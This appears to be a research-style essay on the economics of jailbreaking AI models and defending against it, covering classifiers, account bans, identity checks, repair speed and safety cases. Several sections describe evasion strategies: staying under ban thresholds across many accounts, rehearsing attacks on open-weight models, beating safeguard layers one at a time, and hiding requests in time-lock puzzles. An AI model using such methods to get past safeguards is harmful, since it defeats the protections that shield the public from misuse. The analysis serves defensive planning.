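Attackers can also try a different kind of attack. Training against a strong attack protected the models well against a weaker one of the same kind, but when the attacker put the added text in a very different part of the message, no model of any size reliably kept its protection. In preliminary work on its classifiers, Anthropic similarly found that training a model on successful attacks didn't reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

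*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the work factor directly, in arithmetic operations. It compares Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with a version given extra safety training, by how much computing an attacker needs to make each comply with half of 200 harmful requests. The extra training raised the computing needed 1.4-fold for an attack in which another model rewrites the request, and 1.2-fold for one that uses templates. At *g* = 10, those gains would offset about eight weeks and three weeks of decline, respectively. For a third attack, which uses the model's internals, the success rate within ten attempts rose from 36 to 67 per cent after the extra training.

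Later training can also undo earlier gains. Ehghaghi and colleagues followed another open model, Tulu 3, through three stages of training after its basic version. After the last stage, the attacks cost 2.8 to 8.5 times as much as on the basic version. But the model had been hardest to break after the first stage, when two of the three attacks succeeded on fewer than half the requests within ten attempts.

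These are small models, and their developers had much less to spend on safeguards than OpenAI or Anthropic. A large company has better prospects against known techniques. Timm and colleagues point out that their cheap automated tests could produce millions of attacks for a company to train on. That would help the weaker companies catch up, but it wouldn't let the stronger ones predict what an inventive attacker will try next.

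In the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic, and cite some evidence that safeguards are getting cheaper to circumvent relative to the cost of building and maintaining them. Their main example is that an attacker can plant a hidden weakness in a model by adding as few as 250 malicious documents to its training data. Poisoning training data is different from jailbreaking, so this example is weak evidence of how attackers' costs compare with defenders' costs for misuse safeguards.

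### When layers fail together

The value of a second layer depends, as Schneider warned, on whether it fails independently of the first. Two layers that each miss 1 per cent of attacks together miss 0.01 per cent if their failures are independent, and 1 per cent if they coincide. In general, two layers that each miss a share *m* will both miss

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 0.01 to 0.11 per cent, so the second layer makes attacks 9 times harder instead of 100 times. At a correlation of 0.5, the joint rate is about 0.5 per cent, so the second layer only halves the number of attacks that get through.

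In Anthropic's 2025 tests, each added layer of defence made attacks succeed less often. On a sample of prompts from its bug bounty, attacks succeeded 14 per cent of the time against the model's own refusals, 2 per cent with an input classifier added, and 0.5 per cent with an output classifier as well. The output classifier cut the success rate to a quarter even though Anthropic had built both classifiers from the same model.

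Anthropic's 2026 work suggests that failures can be made more independent by combining safeguards that read different signals. Anthropic compared the scores that a probe and two classifiers gave to the same jailbreak attempts. The larger classifier's scores agreed less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. Pairing the larger classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than pairing it with the smaller classifier, and used less compute. All three were trained on much the same data, so the advantage probably comes from the probe reading the model's internal signals instead of its text.

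A low correlation across thousands of recorded attempts doesn't rule out exceptions that an attacker could find. Layers also protect much less if the attacker can beat them one at a time. A combination lock with four wheels takes up to 10,000 tries, but only 40 if each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit. If one attempt in 100 gets past each of two independent layers, an attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked needs about 10,000 attempts. An attacker who can solve each layer separately and combine the solutions needs about 200. A company can make the layers harder to solve separately, at almost no cost, by not revealing which one blocked a request, though honest users then get a less helpful explanation.

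### What cryptography implies about filters

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue that some filtering problems have no efficient solution. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone completes a long calculation. Extra computers don't speed up the calculation, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. The person who makes the puzzle knows a shortcut that skips nearly all the work.

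The first theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts for which a much faster filter can't tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. The key-length comparison then favours the attacker, who can lengthen the puzzle with almost no extra computation, while the filter would have to do every step to solve it. A second theorem, about outputs, describes a setting in which harm is so hard to judge that even a filter with more computing power than the model can't recognise it.

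The result for prompts assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe, and that the filter is much weaker than the model and has no access to the model's internals. It also assumes that the model will solve such puzzles and follow the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues construct a model that does this and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts.

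The theorems rule out a general guarantee that an external filter using little compute can protect every model. They don't cover probes, which read the model's internal signals and might detect a request after the model has unpacked it. They also don't show that any model in use behaves as they describe, how often jailbreaks escape classifiers in practice, or how much it costs to find one that does. A company therefore needs evidence about its own model and filter.

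### The price of a stricter filter

Wrongful refusals limit the use of classifiers more than computing power does. A developer who lowers a classifier's threshold, the score at which it blocks a request, also blocks more harmless requests. The prototype that withstood Anthropic's 2025 bug bounty refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial product.

A simple model shows how quickly this limit arrives. Suppose a classifier's scores follow two equally wide bell curves, one for harmless requests and one for attacks. At first, the classifier misses 5 per cent of attacks and wrongly refuses 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. The cost of attack work falls tenfold each year, so the company tries to make successful attacks ten times rarer each year. It can do this by lowering the refusal threshold or by building a classifier that separates the two curves more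 widely. The last column gives the distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, needed to keep wrongful refusals at 0.05 per cent.

| Year | Attacks missed | Wrongful refusals if only the threshold changes | Separation needed to avoid more refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.05% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 0.05% | 5% | 6.6 |
| 3 | 0.005% | 15% | 7.2 |

After three years, a company that relied on the threshold alone would be refusing about one harmless request in seven. Students and chemists would be affected most, because Anthropic found that its chemical-weapons classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for questions about chemistry. Passing flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, makes each mistake less disruptive for the user but doesn't reduce the number of mistakes.

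The last column is more encouraging, because the separation has to grow by less each year. If a company could reliably achieve that growth by using more computing, a classifier would behave somewhat like a key. The gains so far have come partly from larger classifiers and more training data, and partly from new designs, such as judging questions and answers together or reading the model's internal signals. Nobody can schedule the next such design, and no published experiment has shown how much computing it takes to widen the separation by a given amount against attackers who adapt.

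## Accounts, identity checks, delay and repair

When a classifier flags a request, the company also learns which account sent it. If the company closes that account, the attacker has to get another, and the price of an account depends more on phone numbers and identity documents than on computing.

In a hypothetical example, an automated search triggers 500,000 flags before it finds a universal jailbreak, and the company bans each account after 50 flags. The attacker therefore needs 10,000 accounts, which cost $50,000 at $5 each. The automated search that UK AISI reported in February 2026 sent one system about 660,000 queries for $330, or 0.05 cents each, from accounts exempt from bans. At that price, 500,000 queries cost $250, so the accounts cost 200 times as much as the queries. Against an attacker with $5,000, the cost of the accounts gives a margin of 10, even if labour is free.

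In general,

cost of accounts = (flags ÷ flags allowed per account) × price per account

In the example, this adds 10 cents to each flagged attempt. Unlike a higher price per query, this cost falls mainly on people whose requests look harmful.

Some of those people are honest. Suppose a security researcher's legitimate work triggers flags at random, averaging 20 a month, and the company resets the count each month.

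| Flags allowed per month | Accounts the attacker needs | Cost at $5 each | Chance that the researcher loses an account in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | $50,000 | Less than one in a million |
| 30 | 16,667 | $83,000 | 2% |
| 20 | 25,000 | $125,000 | 53% |
| 10 | 50,000 | $250,000 | More than 99% |

Lowering the ban threshold from 50 flags to 30 raises the attacker's costs by two thirds, but gives the researcher about a 23 per cent chance of being banned over a year. At thresholds below 30, the company would lose nearly all customers like the researcher unless it had another way to recognise them.

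### Patterns across requests and accounts

A patient attacker can avoid the ban by stopping at 49 flags per account each month. With 1,000 accounts, which cost $5,000, the search then takes a little over ten months. The threshold still limits the attacker's speed, but staying under it cuts the cost by nine tenths.

To catch this attacker, the company has to notice that the 1,000 accounts are under the same control. UK AISI recommends monitoring batches of traffic for suspicious patterns, because defences that judge one interaction at a time do poorly against automated search. Seeing 100,000 slight variations on a blocked request rules out the honest mistake that could explain a single one.

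Anthropic has used this kind of monitoring against companies that copied its models' abilities. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accuses three Chinese AI developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Many of the requests looked harmless individually, but Anthropic identified them because they were repeated across hundreds of accounts, with shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It detected the largest campaign, with 13 million exchanges, while the campaign was still running.

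These campaigns sought training data, not forbidden answers, but linking accounts in the same way could make a jailbreak search much more expensive. If the company recognises 100 accounts as one attacker's and counts their flags together, the attacker gets 50 flags from the whole group instead of 5,000. The 500,000 flags then require a million accounts, or $5 million. Mistaken links can harm legitimate users, such as students at one university who share a network address and ask similar questions.

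Rate limits, waiting periods and identity checks make attacks harder in other ways. If each account is limited to 100 attempts a day, making 500,000 attempts would take almost 14 years with one account and five days with 1,000. An attacker in a hurry therefore needs many accounts at once.

A waiting period of, say, 30 days before a new account gets full access delays the attacker's first search by a month, but it also delays every honest new user. After that, it barely slows an attacker who keeps registering replacement accounts in advance, although the company can look for stockpiles of idle accounts.

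Verified access, which requires proof of identity, lets the company ban a person and not just an account. After each ban, the attacker must borrow, buy or steal another identity. Verification can also help the security researcher in the table, since the company can allow more flags to someone whose work it has checked.

### Charging for attempts in computing

Some systems require each visitor's computer to solve a puzzle before the server responds, a method called proof of work. The computer must find a number that a scrambling function, called a hash, turns into a result starting with enough zero bits. Each additional zero bit required doubles the average work, but the server can check the solution almost instantly.

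*Security Without Detection* (Singh, Roy and Pushkala, 2025) estimates the cost of attacking internet-connected devices. Its example assumes 10,000 attempts, 30 per cent more requests because of decoys, a puzzle of about 524,000 hashes and an eight-second delay per request. The paper puts the cost of computing at about $3 and the cost of the delay at $144, valuing the attacker's time at $50 an hour. Both figures are miscalculated. The inputs give 32 cents for computing and $1,444 for the delay, which makes the delay an even larger share of the total.

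Per-account delays work only while accounts are scarce, because an attacker with many accounts can send requests in parallel. The delays in this example add up to 29 hours, but an attacker with 1,000 accounts could get through them in under two minutes.

The ban adds 10 cents to the cost of each attempt. To add as much, a proof-of-work puzzle would need about 2 billion hashes at the price Singh and colleagues assume, which would take an ordinary processor about four seconds at their assumed speed. But attackers can buy hashes for less. At the lowest price Singh and colleagues consider, for large clusters of graphics chips, 10 cents buys 100 billion hashes. A puzzle that size would make an honest user with an ordinary processor wait more than three minutes for every answer.

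The charge also shrinks as computing gets cheaper, though more slowly than the cost of AI labour, because better AI algorithms don't speed up hashing. If hashing gets cheaper only at the hardware rate of about 1.3-fold a year, the charge halves in about two and a half years. The company can compensate by making the puzzle harder, but honest users have to solve it too.

### Website defences against AI agents

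Websites have long tried to keep automated visitors out, so they offer evidence on whether such barriers still work against AI agents. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) built seven login pages protected by four widely used defences. On these pages they tested seven commercial services that solve the challenges for a fee, and eight AI agents that operate a web browser.

Puzzles offered little protection. The solving services passed every trial of the puzzles they supported, except for one service on the hardest puzzles. They charged between 10 cents and $5 per 1,000 solutions, so requiring a puzzle before every attempt would add at most half a cent to an attacker's cost for each.

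The services did much worse against Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle and scores how trustworthy each session looks. Their success rates averaged 23 per cent, and the highest was 63 per cent. Ousat and colleagues then had four AI agents try to log in with different browsers and accounts. Every agent failed in all 20 attempts with a new account, but each succeeded at least 18 times with an established account with a history of ordinary use.

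In a larger test with the established account, agents completed between 55 and 99 per cent of logins, depending on the agent and the model behind it. reCAPTCHA v3 accepted every login they completed, and the rest failed because the agents made mistakes. Once an attacker had such an account, the defence added no measurable cost per attempt, so the attacker could spread the one-time cost of the account over many attempts.

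This result covers only the check on entry. Ousat and colleagues didn't test what happens when an account later sends requests that a classifier flags. If the company bans the account, the attacker has to pay the one-time cost again. For example, if an established account costs $50 and is banned after 50 flagged attempts, each flagged attempt costs an extra dollar. Requiring an account history then helps the defender, because the attacker can't replace the banned account with a throwaway one.

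Ousat and colleagues advise companies to tie trust to a device or something else the attacker can't easily transfer. They tested in desktop Chrome on their own pages, and the scoring systems may have changed since, so the success rates may not hold elsewhere.

### The market in accounts

The $5 price in the opening example is near the top of the range for basic accounts. Many online services verify a new account by sending a code to a phone number, and dealers sell access to such codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices over the year to July 2025. A code cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in the United Kingdom. The researchers attribute the higher prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID.

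At those prices, 10,000 verifications cost about $49,000 in Japan and $1,000 in the UK. The researchers' attempts to verify American Facebook accounts succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large dealer and more than 90 per cent with another. The index covers social media, shopping and other consumer services, and an AI company may also require a payment card. Still, a company that relies on phone numbers alone may be adding only $1,000 to an attacker's costs, rather than the $50,000 it expects.

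Stricter checks make accounts more expensive, but dealers still sell them. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes dealers who offer accounts that appear to have passed China's national identity check, and others who sell trusted advertising accounts for between £5 and €300. At €300 each, 10,000 accounts would cost €3 million, which would stop most individuals but not a well-funded organisation.

The scale of the opening example is realistic. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those it lost to bans. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes groups linked to China that tried to automate registration and pool accounts, partly to protect against bans. Automation reduces the labour of opening accounts, but the attacker still needs phone numbers, payment methods or identities. Their prices may rise or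 fall, but they are not tied to the price of computing.

An attacker can also buy access from a reseller, so that any bans fall on the reseller's accounts instead of the attacker's. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into a service other programs can use. Of these projects, 93 per cent dated from 2026. About 19 per cent of the projects' routes to AI services could select or rotate accounts. Of the 62 AI services whose terms the team could examine, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved, but only 35 restricted multiple accounts or repeated claims on free allowances.

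Resellers also offer the newest models. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, ten of which charged less than the official price. Answers from seven of those ten differed from the official model's by more than the team's tests allowed, as did answers from two of the other ten. The tests couldn't identify the cause, but an attacker who develops a jailbreak through such a service may not be working on the model they intend to attack.

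Most customers of these services probably want access that is cheap or that they can't get elsewhere, not harmful answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) traces the demand partly to researchers in countries that AI companies don't serve and to students who can't afford official prices. Identity checks and regional bans may therefore push more users with no harmful intent towards resellers, where their traffic makes an attacker's traffic harder to detect.

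### Rehearsal on a private model

The company can ban accounts only for activity it can see. An attacker who develops an attack on an open-weight model, where none of these measures apply, triggers no flags until they try it on the real target. If the attacker in the opening example could do 99 per cent of the search privately, the remaining 5,000 flags would use up 100 accounts, and the cost would fall from $50,000 to $500.

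How useful rehearsal is to an attacker depends on how well the results carry over to the target model. None of FAR.AI's jailbreaks for weaker models was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so success on a weaker model is a poor guide to success on a stronger one. A private model also lacks the target company's classifiers. The attacker can practise getting round refusals and build an imitation of the classifiers, but has to query the real ones to find out how good the imitation is.

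Cheaper labour makes rehearsal more attractive, because building an imitation takes time, and an attacker who pays an expert by the hour may not want to pay for it. Attackers may therefore trigger fewer flags, while the account cost per flag stays the same.

### What a jailbreak earns before its repair

Even a jailbreak that is cheap to find may not be worth finding if the company fixes it soon afterwards. Suppose a jailbreak costs $50,000 to develop and earns its owner $5,000 a day, perhaps through fraud. It pays for itself after ten days, so a company that repairs it within a week leaves the attacker with a loss. The break-even time is

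development cost ÷ earnings per day

If automation cuts the development cost to $5,000, the jailbreak pays for itself in one day. If attack labour became ten times cheaper each year, a company that relied on repair alone would therefore have to cut its repair time from ten days to one day after a year, and to less than two and a half hours after two.

The company can also look for weaknesses before the attacker finds them. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) combines the two defences in a Stackelberg game, in which the company first commits to how much it will spend on discovery and repair, and the attacker sees this choice before deciding how much effort to put into searching.

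The attacker's effort is *a*, and each unit of effort finds a weakness at rate *r*. The company finds and fixes the same weakness at rate *m*. The attacker wins the race with probability

*ra* ÷ (*ra* + *m*)

After an attacker wins, the company repairs the weakness at rate *μ*, so the attacker can use it for an average time of 1/*μ*. If the attacker earns *v* per unit of time and pays *c* per unit of effort, the expected profit is

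(*v*/*μ*) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ca*

The first unit of effort is the most productive. For a very small effort, the attacker earns *vr*/(*mμ*) per unit and pays *c*. Searching is therefore not worth starting when

*m* × *μ* ≥ *vr*/*c*

If attack effort gets ten times cheaper, the right-hand side grows tenfold. The company can restore the balance by making either discovery or repair ten times faster, or by making each about 3.2 times faster (√10). With the second approach, a repair time of ten days would have to fall to about three days after a year and one day after two, which is much less demanding than relying on faster repair alone.

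Majumdar and Chavan also calculate the cheapest way to deter the attacker. When the company invests in both defences, the cost is

2√(*κη* × *vr*/*c*) − *κm*₀ − *ηδ*

Here *κ* and *η* are the prices of an extra unit of discovery and repair, and *m*₀ and *δ* are the company's existing rates of each. If the required rates are far above these, the first term dominates, and a tenfold drop in the cost of attack raises the company's bill about 3.2-fold. If automated testing also makes the company's own discovery ten times cheaper, *κ* falls tenfold along with *c*, and the first term doesn't change. The company then runs ten times as much testing, repairs as fast as before and pays about the same in total.

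In the model, doubling a large budget deters attacks that cost about a quarter as much, because the two rates multiply. This is more favourable to the defender than the results measured for safety training, where doubling the defender's computing less than doubled the attacker's. The model's result depends partly on assuming that each increase in repair speed costs the same as the last. In practice, cutting repair time from ten days to five may require a few more staff, while cutting it from two hours to one may be impossible.

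### Very cheap attacks

A company may also decide that deterrence costs more than the harm it would prevent. Majumdar and Chavan illustrate this with invented numbers in arbitrary units. They set the company's existing rates to 1, then lower the attacker's cost per unit of effort and find the company's best response:

| Attacker's cost per unit of effort | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Chance of compromise | Expected time compromised |
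|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 2.30 | 58% | 0.25 |
| 0.125 | 1 | 2.40 | 73% | 0.30 |

When an attack costs 4, the existing defences are enough. At 0.6, the company pays for much more discovery and faster repair, and the attacker still stays away. When attacks become cheaper than that, the company no longer tries to prevent every attack. It cuts its extra spending on discovery, eventually to nothing, and puts the money into repair.

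Investing in repair is worthwhile even though most attacks now succeed. At the lowest attack cost in the table, a company that could invest only in discovery would spend 0.79 units of time compromised instead of 0.30, and its total cost would be 6.57 instead of 4.10. If the attack cost fell to zero, the best repair rate would be about 2.6. Compromise would be almost certain, but it would last 0.39 units of time instead of 1 unit at the existing repair rate.

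In this model, faster repair still limits the damage after the margin is gone and the attacker can easily afford to break the safeguard. But the model assumes that harm builds up steadily for as long as the weakness stays open. This is reasonable for fraud, where each extra day brings more victims. The assumption fails for an attacker who needs only one set of instructions for a biological weapon, because the attacker will still have the instructions after the weakness is repaired the next morning.

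The attacker in the model also sees the company's defences before acting, pays for the whole search in advance and knows the odds. Real attackers often know neither the defences nor the odds, and some don't care about profit. Majumdar and Chavan didn't fit their numbers to data on real attacks, so the table shows which way spending should move, not how much a company should spend.

In their analysis, the number of testing rounds needed also depends heavily on how many attacks each repair blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 working attacks and each round tries one at random. If a repair blocks only the attack just tried, blocking all 1,000 takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into 20 equal families and a repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 72 rounds. Both figures assume that later updates don't undo earlier repairs and that the list of attacks is finite. If new attacks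 keep appearing, the company may eventually block each one and still have some open at any given time.

### Bounties, disclosure and repair times

Outsiders who report jailbreaks help a company discover them faster. Cheaper search helps these outsiders as well as attackers, provided they have somewhere to send what they find. Piao, Li and Woods, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 per cent had no established channel for reporting vulnerabilities.

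Jailbreaks are harder to report than ordinary software flaws. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific way to report them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then named xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

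The existing programmes have limits too. OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons only from approved participants who sign a confidentiality agreement, so someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies. Anthropic's newer channel for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 is open to anyone and lets researchers tell other affected companies, but it doesn't pay.

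Paying people who report jailbreaks matters because they could sell them instead. The bounty on Anthropic's prototype classifiers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, while the developer in the earlier example made $50,000 by selling one to 500 buyers. Many researchers would never sell to criminals, so a bounty doesn't have to match that amount, but an unpaid reporting channel relies entirely on goodwill.

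The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI support bounty and disclosure programmes for ways to bypass AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They also caution that a company without sound processes behind its programme may mishandle the reports, according to Professional Security. A bounty raises *m* only if someone reads the submissions and acts on them.

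Evidence on the speed of repair is scarce. The law firm Burges Salmon describes one fast case, in which CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and the company deployed fixes within one business day. CAISI's attack combined conventional software flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and engineers can often correct software flaws directly. But repairing a jailbreak may require retraining a classifier and then checking that it hasn't started blocking harmless requests.

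Companies and researchers disagree about how long repairs have to take. Google has said that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also report that companies set their own deadlines and don't promise to act on any particular finding.

They propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports of flaws, alert every affected company and publish how long each model's developer takes to fix them. Software security has had a similar body since 1988, and in July 2026 a group of university researchers released a tool that sends that body reports about AI systems. Published repair times would give outsiders a measured value for *μ*, which they now have to guess.

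## Effort estimates in safety arguments

To decide whether to release a model, a company needs to know what a jailbreak costs and how quickly it can repair one, but also who might attack the safeguards, what they can spend and how much harm they would do if they succeeded. A safety case combines this evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes that definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. If a model can't help with serious harm, its developer can argue from that alone that it is safe. If it can, the argument depends on how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards.

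The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides safeguard evaluation into five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. According to the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a measurement can guide a release only if someone has also set a threshold for it. For example, a developer can't judge whether seven expert hours is enough until it has decided how many it requires.

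### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the whole argument for an imaginary developer. The attackers are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer wants to show that the expected harm its model adds by helping them is below some threshold.

A red team first tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, chosen by experts to represent the steps an attacker would take. The developer records how many answers each tester has obtained after each hour of work. When it would have banned a tester, it instead tells them so and adds the time it would take to get a new account, which a separate team measures. The result is *E*(*r*), the time needed to get past the safeguards for *r* requests.

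A novice who makes *Q* requests a day to an unprotected model gets *r* answers in *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the same progress takes *E*(*r*) longer, so the chances of success are related by

*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days)

Experts then estimate the number of attempts a year, *a*, the harm from each success, *D*, and the distribution *f*(*t*) of the time that novices are willing to spend. The expected harm per year is

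*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates *R* with the protected model available and again with no model. The difference is the harm the model adds.

For example, suppose 100 people start an attempt each year, and the share who persist for at least *t* days is *e*^(−*t*/30), so they persist for an average of 30 days. Each person needs 100 answers and gets two a day. One in ten of those who finish succeeds, and each success causes $100 million of damage.

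| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 200 | 0.13% | $1.3 million |
| Model without safeguards | 50 | 19% | $189 million |
| Safeguards that add 100 days | 150 | 0.67% | $6.7 million |
| Same safeguards, automated search | 60 | 14% | $135 million |

With safeguards, the model adds about $5 million a year in expected damage. If the threshold is $10 million, the developer can release it. Automation then cuts the time attackers spend getting past the safeguards from 100 days to 10, and the expected damage rises 20-fold. The increase is more than tenfold because the safeguards worked mainly by making attackers give up, and most of them no longer do.

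### Where cheap labour enters

Clymer and colleagues measure the attacker's effort in time. An attacker who automates the search may spend an hour on a job that used to take weeks, and pay for computing to do the rest. The developer then has to compare the computing cost with the novice's $30,000, as well as the hours with the time the novice is willing to spend.

The argument also requires testers to be more skilled on average than novices, so that the hours testers need are a conservative estimate of the hours novices would need. But a novice with a good attack program might be faster than an expert working by hand. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by letting testers use anything a novice could get, including other AI models, published jailbreaks and a cash budget. Even then, the estimate is conservative only if testers have the latest attack programs.

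The number of attempts can also change, but Clymer and colleagues hold it fixed even after someone releases a universal jailbreak. If a cheap tool leads twice as many people to try, the expected harm doubles, on top of any increase from the time saved.

The developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month by improving the safeguards or restricting access. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because the attackers still had a lot of work to do after getting answers. A month would be too long for an attack that takes days, a case they leave open. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's hardest test network typically took less than a day.

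Anthropic's repair of the Fable 5 bypass in June 2026 took less than the month assumed for the hypothetical developer. Within 18 days of the government's export controls, it had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though the classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests.

### Three groups of attackers

Estimates based on an average attacker don't show how many more people could afford an attack if its cost fell by a given amount. In an invented example, a universal jailbreak costs $60,000 to develop, mostly in expert wages, and there are 1,055 potential attackers in three groups.

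| Group | Number | Budget each | Can pay $60,000 | Can pay $6,000 | Can pay $600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1,000 | $2,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Small groups | 50 | $20,000 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Well-funded organisations | 5 | $1 million | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 1,055 | | 5 | 55 | 1,055 |

If the attack costs $60,000, the developer can truthfully say that anyone with less than $30,000 can't afford it. A tenfold fall in cost multiplies the number who can afford it by 11, and a second tenfold fall multiplies that number by another 19. A company that watched only the five organisations would notice no change, because they could already afford the attack at $60,000.

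At the start, attackers needed to find an expert willing to help as well as the money to pay one. If only five of the 50 small groups could find such an expert, a tenfold cut in wages would let in only those five, while a program that anyone can run would let in all 50. A safeguard meant to stop unskilled people with small budgets therefore loses protection in two ways when software replaces the expert, because attacks become less expensive and no longer require finding someone willing to help.

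Expected harm grows more slowly than the number of attackers who can afford a jailbreak, because an attacker needs more than a jailbreak to cause harm. Suppose the chance that an attacker with a jailbreak causes serious harm is 20 per cent for an organisation, 5 per cent for a small group and 1 per cent for an individual. The expected number of attackers who cause serious harm is then 1 at the original cost, 3.5 after the first fall in cost and 13.5 after the second.

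A sale could also make the jailbreak available to everyone, so the imaginary developer watches black markets and buys any jailbreak whose price falls to what a novice might pay.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with its July 2026 ranking, can be applied without estimating who the attackers are. It requires reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets practical help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Timm and colleagues note that setting a minimum is much simpler than making a full safety case, which needs detailed modelling of risks. Other companies already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly.

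A failure therefore shows that the developer hasn't matched what its competitors do, but a pass shows much less, as FAR.AI acknowledges. Even a model that resisted all 1,000 random combinations could be vulnerable to about 300,000 of the 100 million or more possible ones.

Cheaper labour changes which jailbreaks are easy to find, though it doesn't change the result of a past test. It also makes adaptive attacks, which version 1.0 of the standard leaves out, cheaper to test. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences develop, so anyone reporting a pass should give the version as well as the date.

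### What developers have committed to

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 developers' policies by the AI evaluation group METR, lists capability thresholds among the shared elements. When a model crosses a threshold, its developer must add safeguards, but the developer still has to judge whether they are strong enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks before it deploys a model with High capability. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, August 2026) reported that OpenAI considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them. Two weeks later, GPT-6 Astra became the first model the company placed at the higher Critical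 level for cybersecurity, which meant stronger safeguards.

Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from one incident. This definition sets a size for the harm, while Clymer and colleagues' threshold also needs a probability. The limit of $10 million a year in the example above would allow one $1 billion incident a century.

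Developers are cautious about how rigorous such arguments can be. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which concerns training rather than misuse, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

When it redeployed Fable 5, Anthropic described successful jailbreaks of the model as "very costly and high-effort to produce". It didn't give a price or say for whom the cost is high. Anthropic's draft severity scale is more specific, but two of its four scores depend on how scarce skilled labour is. A jailbreak scores low for ease of use if it takes skilled prompting and many retries, and zero for ease of discovery if finding it takes months of specialist work. A program can retry easily and may cut those months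 to days, so both scores can become outdated even if the jailbreak doesn't change.

Anthropic already handles this problem in another part of the scale, which measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Its example is a jailbreak that lets a model find the software flaw Log4Shell. This jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw. Anthropic could date its scores for human effort in the same way, though these would tend to rise over time.

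### What an estimate has to state

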